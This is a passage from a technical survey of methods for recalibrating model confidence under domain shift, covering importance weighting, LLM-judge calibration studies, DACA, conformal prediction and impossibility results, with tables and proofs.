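|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 27 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.232 | 0.257 | 9 | 11 |
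| Office-31 | 18 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.185 | 12 | 12 |
| VisDA | 3 | 0.316 | 0.229 | 0.233 | 0.387 | 0 | 3 |
| DomainNet | 12 | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.246 | 1 | 10 |

Park and colleagues' method increased the error in 22 of the 60 cases and TransCal increased it in 36, so "in many cases" is fair. But Park and colleagues' method reduced the error in 37 cases, which contradicts Penso and Goldberger's stronger claim that earlier methods don't work at all. Both methods did worse against the source temperature, which Park and colleagues' method beat in 15 cases and TransCal in only 6. TransCal's error in one Office-31 case, 0.870, is so high that it may be a failed fit or a misprint. Without that case, TransCal's average error on Office-31 is 0.145, still above the 0.130 for no calibrator.

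Moreo's results on text are similar. In both studies, a simple calibrator fitted on the source usually did better than importance weighting. These results conflict with the TransCal researchers' own tests, where TransCal's ECE on Office-Home was 0.135, compared with 0.168 for the source temperature. Penso and Goldberger also report ordinary ECE for Office-Home. With a variant of the same training method, CDAN, they again got 0.168 for the source temperature, but 0.221 for TransCal.

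Both studies used Office-Home and ECE, so neither the images nor the error measure can explain this difference. Differences between the trained networks probably explain part of it. Penso and Goldberger tested TransCal with the same images and calibration code on two kinds of network. It lowered the average error from 0.313 to 0.221 for networks trained with the CDAN variant and raised it from 0.240 to 0.296 for networks trained with DANN. But domain-adapted training can't fully explain why weighting has done poorly, because Moreo's classifiers had no such training.

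Unstable weights are another likely cause. On Office-Home with the CDAN variant, the average source temperature of 1.87 was too low. Weighting should have raised it, but Park and colleagues' method lowered it to 1.46 and TransCal lowered it to 1.57. In two tasks with clip art as the target domain, Park and colleagues' method produced temperatures of 0.57 and 0.50, when the best values were about 3.5. This made badly overconfident networks even more confident.

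Penso and Goldberger attribute importance weighting's poor results to its assumption that source images resembling the target are more useful for calibration. Their results don't show whether that assumption is false or the weights were badly estimated, since the paper reports neither the effective sample sizes nor a test with known weights. Afrin and Shihab decline to infer conditional shift from the failure of a single weighting procedure.

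All 60 cases involve images, and every network in them had been trained to make the two domains look alike. The text tests all used two-class sentiment data with the same share of positives in every collection. The methods could rank differently on text classifiers with many classes, or when topics and class proportions change at once.

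## Do the methods work on language models?

A language model can move to a new domain from one request to the next, such as from answering trivia to summarizing a dialogue or writing code. Afrin and Shihab tested recalibration across many such moves in their study of language-model judges. Two of their methods used ungraded target data. Neither did clearly better than ordinary Platt scaling, and one did worse on average than no correction. DACA, a different approach that needs no source domain, has done much better on multiple-choice questions.

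### Thirteen judges and eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab took 40 items from each of eight English datasets. These contain mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), questions about a passage (SQuAD), two kinds of yes/no question (BoolQ and StrategyQA), texts to summarize (SAMSum), coding tasks (HumanEval) and questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA). A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered every item. Each judge then received the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, and scored the small model's answer for correctness from 0 to 1. The reference answer gave the judges help that a model lacks when it states confidence in its own answer.

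Fixed rules determined which answers were correct. In mathematics, for example, the last number had to match the reference answer, and code had to pass the official unit tests. Summaries have no such test, so the researchers measured their overlap with a reference summary and used a small language model to label borderline cases. About 65% of the summaries were borderline, and a strict overlap rule matched only 32.5% of the final labels, so the results for summaries are doubtful.

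The first eight judges have between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each can move from any of the eight domains to any of the other seven, which gives $8 \times 8 \times 7 = 448$ transfers. The researchers repeated these transfers with answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B (another 448). They also added four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters (224 transfers) and one larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (56 transfers), for a total of 1,176.

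The researchers split each domain's 40 items into sets of 24 and 16. When a domain was the source, they fitted the calibrator to the 24 graded answers. When it was the target, they tested on those 24 and used the texts and scores of the other 16 without their grades. For comparison, they also fitted calibrators using those 16 grades.

### Results for the first eight judges

The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414 on the target. The table shows how each calibrator changed it over the 448 main transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the calibrator made the Brier score worse.

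| Calibrator | Change in Brier score | 95% interval | Brier score afterwards | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature | −0.147 | −0.231 to −0.081 | 0.267 | 0.13 |
| Source Platt scaling | −0.052 | −0.149 to +0.005 | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | −0.052 | −0.153 to +0.007 | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | +0.023 | −0.050 to +0.088 | 0.437 | 0.49 |
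| Temperature pooled over the seven other domains | −0.163 | −0.245 to −0.090 | 0.251 | 0.17 |
| Temperature fitted on 16 target labels | −0.171 | −0.254 to −0.097 | 0.243 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels | −0.136 | −0.227 to −0.056 | 0.278 | 0.12 |

Weighting made no difference to Platt scaling, and the label-shift correction raised the average error. The temperature fitted on 16 target labels did best, but its interval overlaps heavily with those of the other two temperatures.

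Even the best result is poor. Only the temperature fitted on target labels beats the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from assigning 0.5 to every answer, and only by 0.007. Much of the benefit of temperature scaling here probably comes from making extreme scores less extreme, which can help regardless of which domain the grades came from.

Platt scaling can instead pull scores toward the source accuracy. In 20.3% of the source fits, its slope fell below 0.01, so the calibrator practically ignored the judge's score and gave every answer about the same confidence. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to extreme source accuracies in such small samples. Suppose 90% of the source answers are correct but only 30% of the target answers are. A calibrator that assigns 0.9 to everything then has a target Brier score of

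$$0.3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.7 \times 0.9^2 = 0.57,$$

more than twice the score for assigning 0.5.

Both methods that use ungraded target data were built on Platt scaling, so they share this weakness. The study did not test a weighted temperature. The methods also had only 16 ungraded items from each target domain, whereas real operators might have thousands. The study therefore shows that these methods can fail with very little data, but not how well they would do with the amount usually available.

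The methods ranked similarly on the second small model's answers. The source temperature lowered the Brier score by 0.143, plain Platt scaling by 0.058 and weighted Platt scaling by 0.067. The label-shift correction raised it by 0.043 and did harm in 59% of transfers. A temperature fitted on 16 target labels again did best, lowering the score by 0.155 and doing harm in 5% of transfers. The main conclusions also held for the first model's answers when the researchers reworded the prompt or divided the items differently.

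A lower Brier score did not guarantee better decisions. In one test, the researchers accepted every answer with confidence of at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to every other answer. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728.

The difference in accuracy between the domains also did not reliably predict which transfers would go badly. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 for the first model's answers, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for the second model's. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 graded target answers predicted this more reliably, but operators with those grades could fit a temperature to them instead.

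### Do stronger judges benefit more?

Stronger judges had better raw scores, which left less for a calibrator to correct. These are the averages for answers from the first small model:

| Judges | Raw Brier score | Change with source Platt scaling | Change with Platt scaling on 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
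| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on source labels did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was worse on average than no correction, while Platt scaling fitted on target labels never did harm. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive rather than established because it includes only one commercial model. That model dates from September 2025, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

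The individual transfers are also very noisy because each has only 24 test answers. Many share a judge, questions and answers, so the 1,176 transfers provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would. All the answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier for a judge to spot than those of a stronger model.

Platt scaling can carry over better than it did here. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits a Platt map on one of three datasets and applies it unchanged to the other two. It reports improvements for every pair of domains with each of three measures of confidence. The most robust measure was semantic uncertainty, which is based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning. A map from another domain occasionally did better than one fitted on the target, when the target had too little miscalibration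 for a reliable fit. Platt scaling may have carried over better because the model's errors were similar in all three domains, so a correction for one also suited the others.

### Four artificial shifts

The real tasks alone can't show why weighting failed. Afrin and Shihab therefore built four shifts from the scores of the twelve open judges, with a known relation between score and correctness. They ran each test 30 times per judge, using 200 source answers and 2,000 target answers each time. The table gives average Brier scores on the target. The estimated correction is importance weighting, except under label shift, where it is the EM procedure.

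| Shift | Plain Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift that Platt scaling cannot fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first test, accuracy drops sharply at the median score, so weighting has to help if it is implemented correctly. Estimated weights did as well as the true ones in this test. Under the mild shift, even the true weights brought no improvement.

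To create label shift, the researchers lowered the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points. The EM procedure achieved about a third of the improvement possible with the true weights. Because the procedure was designed for label shift, its harm on the real tasks suggests that those changes of domain were not pure label shift, although the tiny samples may have contributed to the harm.

The conditional shift experiment kept the scores the same but reversed how accurate the answers were at each score. Where 80% of answers had been correct, only 20% now were, and no reweighting can fix that mismatch.

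These tests show that the weighting procedure works when its assumptions hold, but they are easier than real transfers. The artificial covariate shifts depend only on the judge's score, a single number, and the tests use 200 source answers instead of 24.

### Perfect separation with nearly equal weights

On the real tasks, the domain classifier had a median AUROC of 1.0, so it typically ranked every target text above every source text. This suggests that the domains do not overlap. Yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, so the weights were typically almost equal.

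The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives half of the source questions a probability of 0.32 of coming from the target and the other half 0.35, while every target question gets 0.45 or more. The separation is perfect. With 24 source and 16 target questions, the sample-size correction is $24/16 = 1.5$, so the weights are

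$$1.5 \times \frac{0.32}{0.68} \approx 0.71 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.5 \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.81.$$

After normalization, the weights are about 0.93 and 1.07, and the effective sample size is 23.9. The weighted fit is therefore almost the same as the unweighted one, as in the study.

Afrin and Shihab capped the largest 5% of weights and used logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. With so few texts, such a penalty tends to keep the estimated probabilities close together. If the domains had no overlap, a well-calibrated classifier would put every unnormalized weight near zero. A high effective sample size can therefore mean the classifier failed to measure the shift.

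The researchers conclude that source and target texts barely overlapped in the word features they used, and they make no claim about other features. Their AUROC is weaker evidence for this than it seems because, without cross-fitting, a classifier with many word features can usually separate 40 training texts perfectly, even if they all come from the same domain. A lack of overlap is still plausible for moves such as mathematics to code. More texts would then make the problem easier to detect but would not supply the missing source examples.

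### DACA: using a pretrained model as a reference

Weighting needs source examples that resemble the target. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using a second language model as the reference. The method relies on the finding that pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant, tends to make it overconfident.

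Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment or DACA, uses ungraded questions from the target domain:

1. Give each question to the post-trained model and to a pretrained model, and record the probability that each assigns to every option.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same option.
3. Choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's on those questions.
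4. Apply that temperature to all of the post-trained model's answers.

In step 3, DACA minimizes the average of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(x;T)},$$

where $p_k$ is the pretrained model's probability for option $k$ and $q_k$ is the post-trained model's probability after temperature scaling. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

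Including questions on which the pretrained and post-trained models disagree would make the temperature too high. If the pretrained model gives 0.7 to option A and the post-trained model chooses option B, the 0.7 doesn't estimate the chance that B is correct. Matching the two sets of probabilities would lower the post-trained model's confidence in B, even if post-training had corrected a mistake.

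In a hypothetical example, a pretrained model answers 1,000 two-option questions with a confidence of 0.7 on each and gets 700 right, so it is calibrated. The post-trained model has a confidence of 0.95 on each of the same questions.

| Questions | Number | Pretrained model correct | Post-trained model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice | 800 | 610 | 610 |
| Different choices | 200 | 90 | 110 |
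| All | 1,000 | 700 | 720 |

If the fit uses every question, the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's choice an average probability of $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. The fitted temperature of 6.0 then lowers the post-trained model's confidence to 0.62, ten percentage points below its accuracy of 0.72. DACA fits only the 800 questions on which the two models agree, which gives a temperature of 3.5 and a confidence of 0.70, two points below the accuracy.

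The remaining errors partly cancel because, at a confidence of 0.70, the post-trained model is underconfident on questions where the two models agree (76% correct) and overconfident on the others (55% correct). Agreement is evidence that an answer is correct, but DACA gives both groups the same confidence in this example.

With two options, the best temperature for a disagreement considered alone is infinite, because the post-trained model's confidence in its choice stays above 0.5 at any finite temperature. Luo and colleagues extend this claim to any number of options $K$, provided that the pretrained model gives the chosen option a probability below $1/K$. The extended claim does not always hold, because the best temperature can be finite if, for example, the pretrained model's favorite is a close second for the post-trained model. Their broader point still applies, since many disagreements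 raise the temperature.

### How well does DACA work?

Calibrating a post-trained model does not require its own pretrained version, so it is possible even for commercial models whose pretrained versions are not public. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, using three much smaller pretrained models.

| Pretrained model | Its own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE after DACA |
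|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45% | 7.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.99% | 7.82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.42% | 6.99% |

Without a calibrator, GPT-4o's ECE was 21.23%. Each reference removed more than 60% of that error, and better-calibrated references gave slightly better results. Operators without target grades could not have known that Gemma was the best of the three, but choosing another would have made little difference.

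The researchers also compared DACA with a temperature fitted on labels from the target task. They fitted DACA on ungraded questions from the same collection, so the domain did not change between fitting and use in these tests. The table gives ECE for several models.

| Model | Questions | No calibrator | DACA | Temperature fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
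| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

On MMLU, DACA beat the labeled temperature for 4 of 11 models and was never more than about 1.2 percentage points worse. That comparison favors DACA because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, with few labels per subject, and the labeled temperature should improve with more. On MedMCQA the two methods performed similarly. On MathQA's mathematics questions, DACA halved the specialized model's ECE, but the labeled temperature reduced it by four fifths.

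DACA also works for free-text answers if the prompt asks both models whether a given answer is correct. The probability of "yes" then replaces the option probabilities. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052.

DACA needs no source labels, but it assumes that the pretrained model's confidence is about right on the target questions where both models agree, and that the same temperature works for the rest. Operators can't verify either assumption without grades. In the health minister example, both models may have learned the old name. They would then agree on the wrong answer with high confidence, which would lead DACA to keep the confidence high.

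The method also needs the probability of each option, which some commercial services do not provide. The prompts in the multiple-choice tests asked for only the option letter. If a model reasons at length before answering, its option probabilities depend on that reasoning, so they are less directly comparable to a pretrained model's.

### Prompt embeddings as weights

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) return to importance weighting but use embeddings instead of word counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The method produces sets of possible answers instead of adjusted confidences.

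Conformal prediction aims to produce a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the probability the model gave to the right option on each graded source question and finds a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The answer set for a new question contains every option at or above the cutoff. The guarantee requires source and target questions to come from the same distribution.

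In a variant of the easy/hard example, the right option's probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 on easy questions and between 0 and 1 on hard ones. When 75% of the source questions are easy, a cutoff of 0.40 includes the right option 90% of the time. If only 25% of the target questions are easy, the same cutoff includes it 70% of the time. Weighting easy questions by 1/3 and hard ones by 3 lowers the cutoff to about 0.13 and restores the rate to 90%.

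Lin and colleagues compute an embedding of 384 numbers for each prompt and train a domain classifier on the embeddings. The odds from this classifier give each source question a weight $w_i$, as in weighted temperature scaling. Their cutoff is the highest value $c$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,p_i \ge c} w_i \;\ge\; 0.9\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + \lambda\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the right option on source question $i$. The researchers set $\lambda$ to the largest source weight. This makes the method more cautious when a few questions dominate. If no cutoff satisfies the condition, the set contains every option.

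Their bounds relate this caution to the effective sample size. For a 90% target, the set must contain every option if this size is below 9, and the cutoff is always usable if it is above 81. A weighted temperature has no such safeguard and gives a precise-looking confidence even when the temperature depends on one or two answers. But if the classifier wrongly gives all source questions equal weights, as it nearly did in the judge study, weighted conformal prediction becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

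The researchers tested 16 open models, including older ones such as Llama-2, on six-option questions from MMLU. They grouped the questions into 17 subjects and used each subject as a source for every other, which gives 272 pairs. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models its median coverage was below 90%. The weighted method had higher median coverage for all 16 models and fewer severe shortfalls, but its prediction sets were modestly larger. Results were similar with other embeddings and classifiers.

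The improvement was greatest where ordinary conformal prediction did worst. The researchers take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift, but any lower cutoff could also help more where the sets often miss the right answer. Comparing the weighted sets with unweighted sets of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

The moves were also milder than those in the judge study, because all the questions had the same format and came from one benchmark. The method's guarantee falls below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the right option's probability differs between source and target questions. Operators can't calculate that amount without target grades. They could use the same embedding weights to fit a temperature, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

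### Adaptive Platt scaling

Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, also draw on the theory of domain shift, but their method needs graded answers from the target domain. For each of three collections, they fitted the calibrator on graded answers to 720 of 1,200 questions and tested it on questions from the same collection. The "shift" in their theory is between the confidence a model states with its first answer, $z$, and the confidence it states after reconsidering that answer, $z'$.

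Ordinary Platt scaling uses only one of these numbers. The adaptive version combines both with the type of question:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a_1 z' + a_2 z z' + a_3 z + \sum_i b_i d_i + b_0.$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the question belongs to type $i$ and 0 otherwise, so each type has its own offset. Sicilia and Alikhani measured how much of the variance in correctness the adjusted confidence explained. Averaged across four models, ordinary Platt scaling explained 3.2% when applied to the first confidence and 2.5% when applied to the reconsidered confidence. The adaptive version explained 5.0%. Most of the gain came from BBH, a set of logic tasks, where the variance explained rose from 5.0% to 9.5%.

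Even a 5% reduction in Brier score is small. For a model that is right half the time, it means a score of 0.2375 instead of the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every answer. With one model on one collection, the adaptive version did worse than assigning the model's average accuracy to every answer.

The offsets show how much the reliability curve can differ between subjects. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the offset was about −2.0 for law and −0.3 for psychology. If a pair of stated confidences corresponded to a 50% chance of being correct in psychology, the same pair would correspond to only about a 15% chance in law. These estimates are rough because the 720 graded answers were spread over all the subjects. If they are close to correct, a calibrator fitted on psychology questions would leave the model badly overconfident on law, and weighting the psychology questions could help only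 if some of them resembled legal ones.

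## What happens when the link between confidence and correctness changes?

Importance weighting corrects for a changed mix of questions, as long as the model is as likely as before to get each kind of question right. If that probability also changes, the correction is wrong, and the unlabeled data can't be used to detect the error.

### When hard questions become harder

In the example with easy and hard questions at confidence 0.8, easy questions make up 75% of the source and 25% of the target. The model gets 90% of the easy source questions and 50% of the hard ones right, so weighting estimates a target accuracy of 0.60. Now suppose that the model gets only 30% of the hard target questions right, perhaps because they concern newer drugs. The true accuracy is then

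$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.45.$$

The weighted estimate is still 0.60, because it takes the accuracy on hard questions from the source grades. The table compares this case with two others.

| Accuracy on hard target questions | True target accuracy | Raw confidence minus accuracy | Weighted confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0 |
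| 0.7 | 0.75 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

In the top row, weighting still removes more than half of the error. In the bottom row, it triples the size of the error and turns slight overconfidence into underconfidence.

The operators have the same source grades, target questions and confidences in all three cases, so any method would give them the same estimate each time. Averaging the raw confidences, for example, gives 0.80 in every row rather than 0.60. Collecting more target questions would only make the estimate of 0.60 more precise.

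### Why no unlabeled method can guarantee calibration

Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem affects every method. If the probability of a correct answer to a target input can be anything, then for any procedure there are two target domains with identical unlabeled data, and the procedure's calibration error is at least 1/4 in one of them.

The proof uses a target domain that consists of a single input with a single confidence. In Target A, the answer is correct with probability 1/4. In Target B, it is correct with probability 3/4. The source grades and the ungraded target data are the same in both cases, so the procedure returns the same adjusted confidence $q$. Its calibration errors are $|q - 1/4|$ and $|q - 3/4|$, and by the triangle inequality

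$$\left|q - \tfrac14\right| + \left|q - \tfrac34\right| \ge \tfrac12.$$

At least one of the two errors is therefore 1/4 or more. The safest choice is $q = 1/2$, which is wrong by exactly 1/4 in both domains. A randomized procedure does no better, since the inequality also holds for its average errors.

The 1/4 depends on the probabilities chosen for the proof. If the answer were always wrong in Target A and always right in Target B, the minimum would be 1/2. The argument also applies to domains with more than one input. If the operators trust the 90% for easy questions but know nothing about hard target questions, the target accuracy could be anywhere from 0.225 to 0.975. Even the midpoint, 0.60, could be off by as much as 0.375.

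This result is consistent with the proof that weighted source loss equals target loss, because that proof assumes covariate shift and overlap. If the source contains the input and its probability of a correct answer is the same in both domains, the operators can use the source grades to tell whether they face Target A or Target B. If the input is missing from the source, both targets are compatible with covariate shift, and the operators can't tell them apart from the grades.

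### Same accuracy, opposite errors

Knowing the model's accuracy on the target domain would not be enough to recalibrate its confidence either. In another proof by Afrin and Shihab, half the answers in every domain have confidence 1/4 and half have confidence 3/4.

| Confidence | Share correct, source | Share correct, Target A | Share correct, Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
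| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both targets have the same accuracy as the source. The calibration error is zero in Target A but 1/2 in Target B, where each confidence is off by 1/2. Accuracy matching would not change the scores for either target, since average confidence already equals accuracy.

The one safe option for operators who know that accuracy is 1/2 is to assign 0.5 to every answer. This is calibrated in both targets but doesn't help identify which answers are likely to be wrong. If the operators assign different confidences to the two groups, their calibration errors on the two targets sum to at least 1/2. To do better, they have to know which group is more accurate.

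### The impossibility theorems of 2010

The idea of comparing two targets that look alike is older than its use in calibration. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, applied it to the problem of training a classifier with labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. They examined three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as measured by sets that the available classifiers can distinguish.
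- A single classifier has low error in both domains.

Earlier work had shown that learning succeeds when the source and target inputs are similar and a single classifier does well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift can't replace either assumption. For any learning algorithm and any sample size, some labeling of the target satisfies covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions, but gives the learned classifier an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

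One of their examples uses numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. The source contains only the odd multiples of a tiny step, all labeled 0, and the target contains only the even multiples. Every interval contains nearly the same share of each, so the two distributions count as similar even though they have no input in common. Covariate shift therefore holds whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1, and we can't tell which from the source labels. Full prompts pose much the same problem, because trivia prompts hardly ever recur among medical ones.

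Another pair of examples concerns weighting. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those from 0.7 to 0.9 have label 0, and the rest have label 1. All the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must choose a cutoff and assign label 1 below it and label 0 above it.

Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of the source and gives every target input label 0. With weights, only the source examples above 0.9 count. These have label 1, so the cutoff moves up to 1 and every target input gets label 1. Weighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the true target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The learner has the same data in both cases. The case where weighting fails violates covariate shift as described here, but Ben-David and colleagues can restore the assumption by again separating the inputs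 into odd and even multiples.

They note that the outcome would be the same even if the domains overlapped slightly, with each giving a very small probability to the inputs it is missing. In practice, the few examples of those inputs would have enormous weights.

These theorems concern worst-case classification error, so they do not show that a typical change of domain is this harmful. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabeled target inputs, so unlabeled data provably help.

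### How the link changes in language models

**Changed answer format.** A model's confidence in the same answer can change greatly with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. It held each answer and its grade fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. After the bare question, this confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a stated probability, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20.

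Average ECE was almost the same in the two cases (0.309 and 0.308), although the error had changed from underconfidence to overconfidence. A calibrator fitted with one prompt could therefore make calibration much worse with the other. For example, an offset that raises 0.149 to 0.50 would raise 0.732 to 0.94. The ranking of answers by confidence also changed (AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757), so no strictly increasing calibrator could convert one set of confidences into the other. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Operators can avoid this particular problem by using the same prompt in both domains.

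The effect of a new format can also depend on the model. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* compares full conversations with their summaries.

This 2026 paper reports similar accuracy in both formats on a guessing game, but different calibration. With a confidence measure based on whether the information so far is sufficient, summarizing raised the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B from 7.0 to 24.6 points and lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 40.3 to 9.8. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports that its correctness score, calibrated on short question-and-answer pairs, worked less well on free-form trivia answers.

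The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models make more errors on less popular topics, but their confidence does not fall in proportion. Finlay and colleagues' 7B model fits this pattern, since it was well calibrated on mathematics but badly overconfident on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions.

Their tests also show how little source calibration can reveal about such topics. Their method trains the model's confidence before reasoning on its success rate over several attempts, and its confidence after reasoning on whether the specific answer was correct. Swapping these two training targets slightly improved the 7B model's ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but worsened it on SimpleQA, from 0.296 to 0.529. Operators who compared the two versions only on mathematics would have chosen the one that was much worse calibrated on SimpleQA.

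**Misleading questions.** A question can have a wrong answer that is more famous than the right one. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) links such answers to overconfidence. Across six models and three datasets, the average confidence on incorrect answers was 0.765, and ECE was 0.356. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that adding popular wrong options to multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy. If a target domain contains many such questions, high confidence can become a much weaker sign of correctness, as in a mild version of Target B.

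Some of these cases are conditional shift only because the operators measure too few features. If the domain classifier also takes topic popularity as an input, a move to obscure topics may be only a change in the mix of questions, which weights can correct. *Popular but Wrong* estimates popularity from Wikidata and Wikipedia, so operators could compute it for ungraded answers. In that paper, using popularity for calibration reduced ECE from 0.356 to 0.050. No such feature would help when the health minister is replaced, because neither the question nor the model's answer changes.

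### Assuming that the change is small

Operators can still obtain a guarantee if they replace "the link stays the same" with "the link changes by at most $d$." Let $q_s(x)$ and $q_t(x)$ be the probabilities of a correct answer to input $x$ in the source and the target, and suppose that $|q_t(x) - q_s(x)| \le d$ for every target input. With correct weights and full overlap, the weighted source data give the curve

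$$r(s) = \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[q_s(X) \mid S = s\bigr],$$

which combines source accuracies with the target mix. The true target curve is the same average with $q_t$ in place of $q_s$. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\bigl|P_t(Y=1 \mid S=s) - r(s)\bigr| &= \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_t[q_t(X) - q_s(X) \mid S=s]\,\bigr| \\
&\le \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\,|q_t(X) - q_s(X)|\,\bigm|\, S=s\,\bigr] \le d.
\end{aligned}$$

A calibrator that follows $r(s)$ therefore has a calibration error of at most $d$ on the target. In the example, accuracy on hard questions fell by 0.2, so $d = 0.2$ and the true accuracy must be between 0.40 and 0.80. The actual error of 0.15 is smaller because accuracy on the easy quarter of the questions did not change.

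The guarantee is weaker without weighting. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents an older bound on the target error of a classifier trained on the source. The bound adds the average change in the link over source inputs to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to the same set of inputs. By the same reasoning, the unweighted estimate of accuracy at confidence 0.8 could be off by as much as $0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55$. The 0.50 comes from the changed mix of inputs, and weighting removes it.

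Missing overlap also widens the range. If a share $u$ of the target questions at some confidence level has no counterpart in the source, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1. The target accuracy at that level then lies between

$$(1-u)(r-d) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)(r+d) + u,$$

where $r$ is now the weighted estimate for the questions that do have a counterpart. Suppose that 30% of the medical questions concern drug doses, which never occur in the trivia set. With $r = 0.60$ and $d = 0.05$, the range is 0.385 to 0.755.

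The operators can't estimate $d$ from ungraded data, but they can work backward from their decision. If they accept answers with a weighted confidence of 0.60 and need at least half of them to be right, they can tolerate a $d$ of up to 0.10. They can then ask a clinician whether a drop of ten percentage points is plausible. Ben-David and colleagues likewise argue that a good assumption should be one that a domain expert can judge.

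### A coverage bound for shifted images

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, instead assume that the class proportions stay the same and that the inputs within each class move by a bounded distance, as when a sensor becomes noisier. The probability of a class given an input may then change, so weighting is not enough in general.

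Their method produces sets of possible classes instead of confidences. It labels each target input with the classifier's own prediction and finds the cutoff that would include these predicted labels with a chosen frequency, $1-\alpha$. The proof that the sets also cover the true class has three steps:

1. The set includes the predicted class with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
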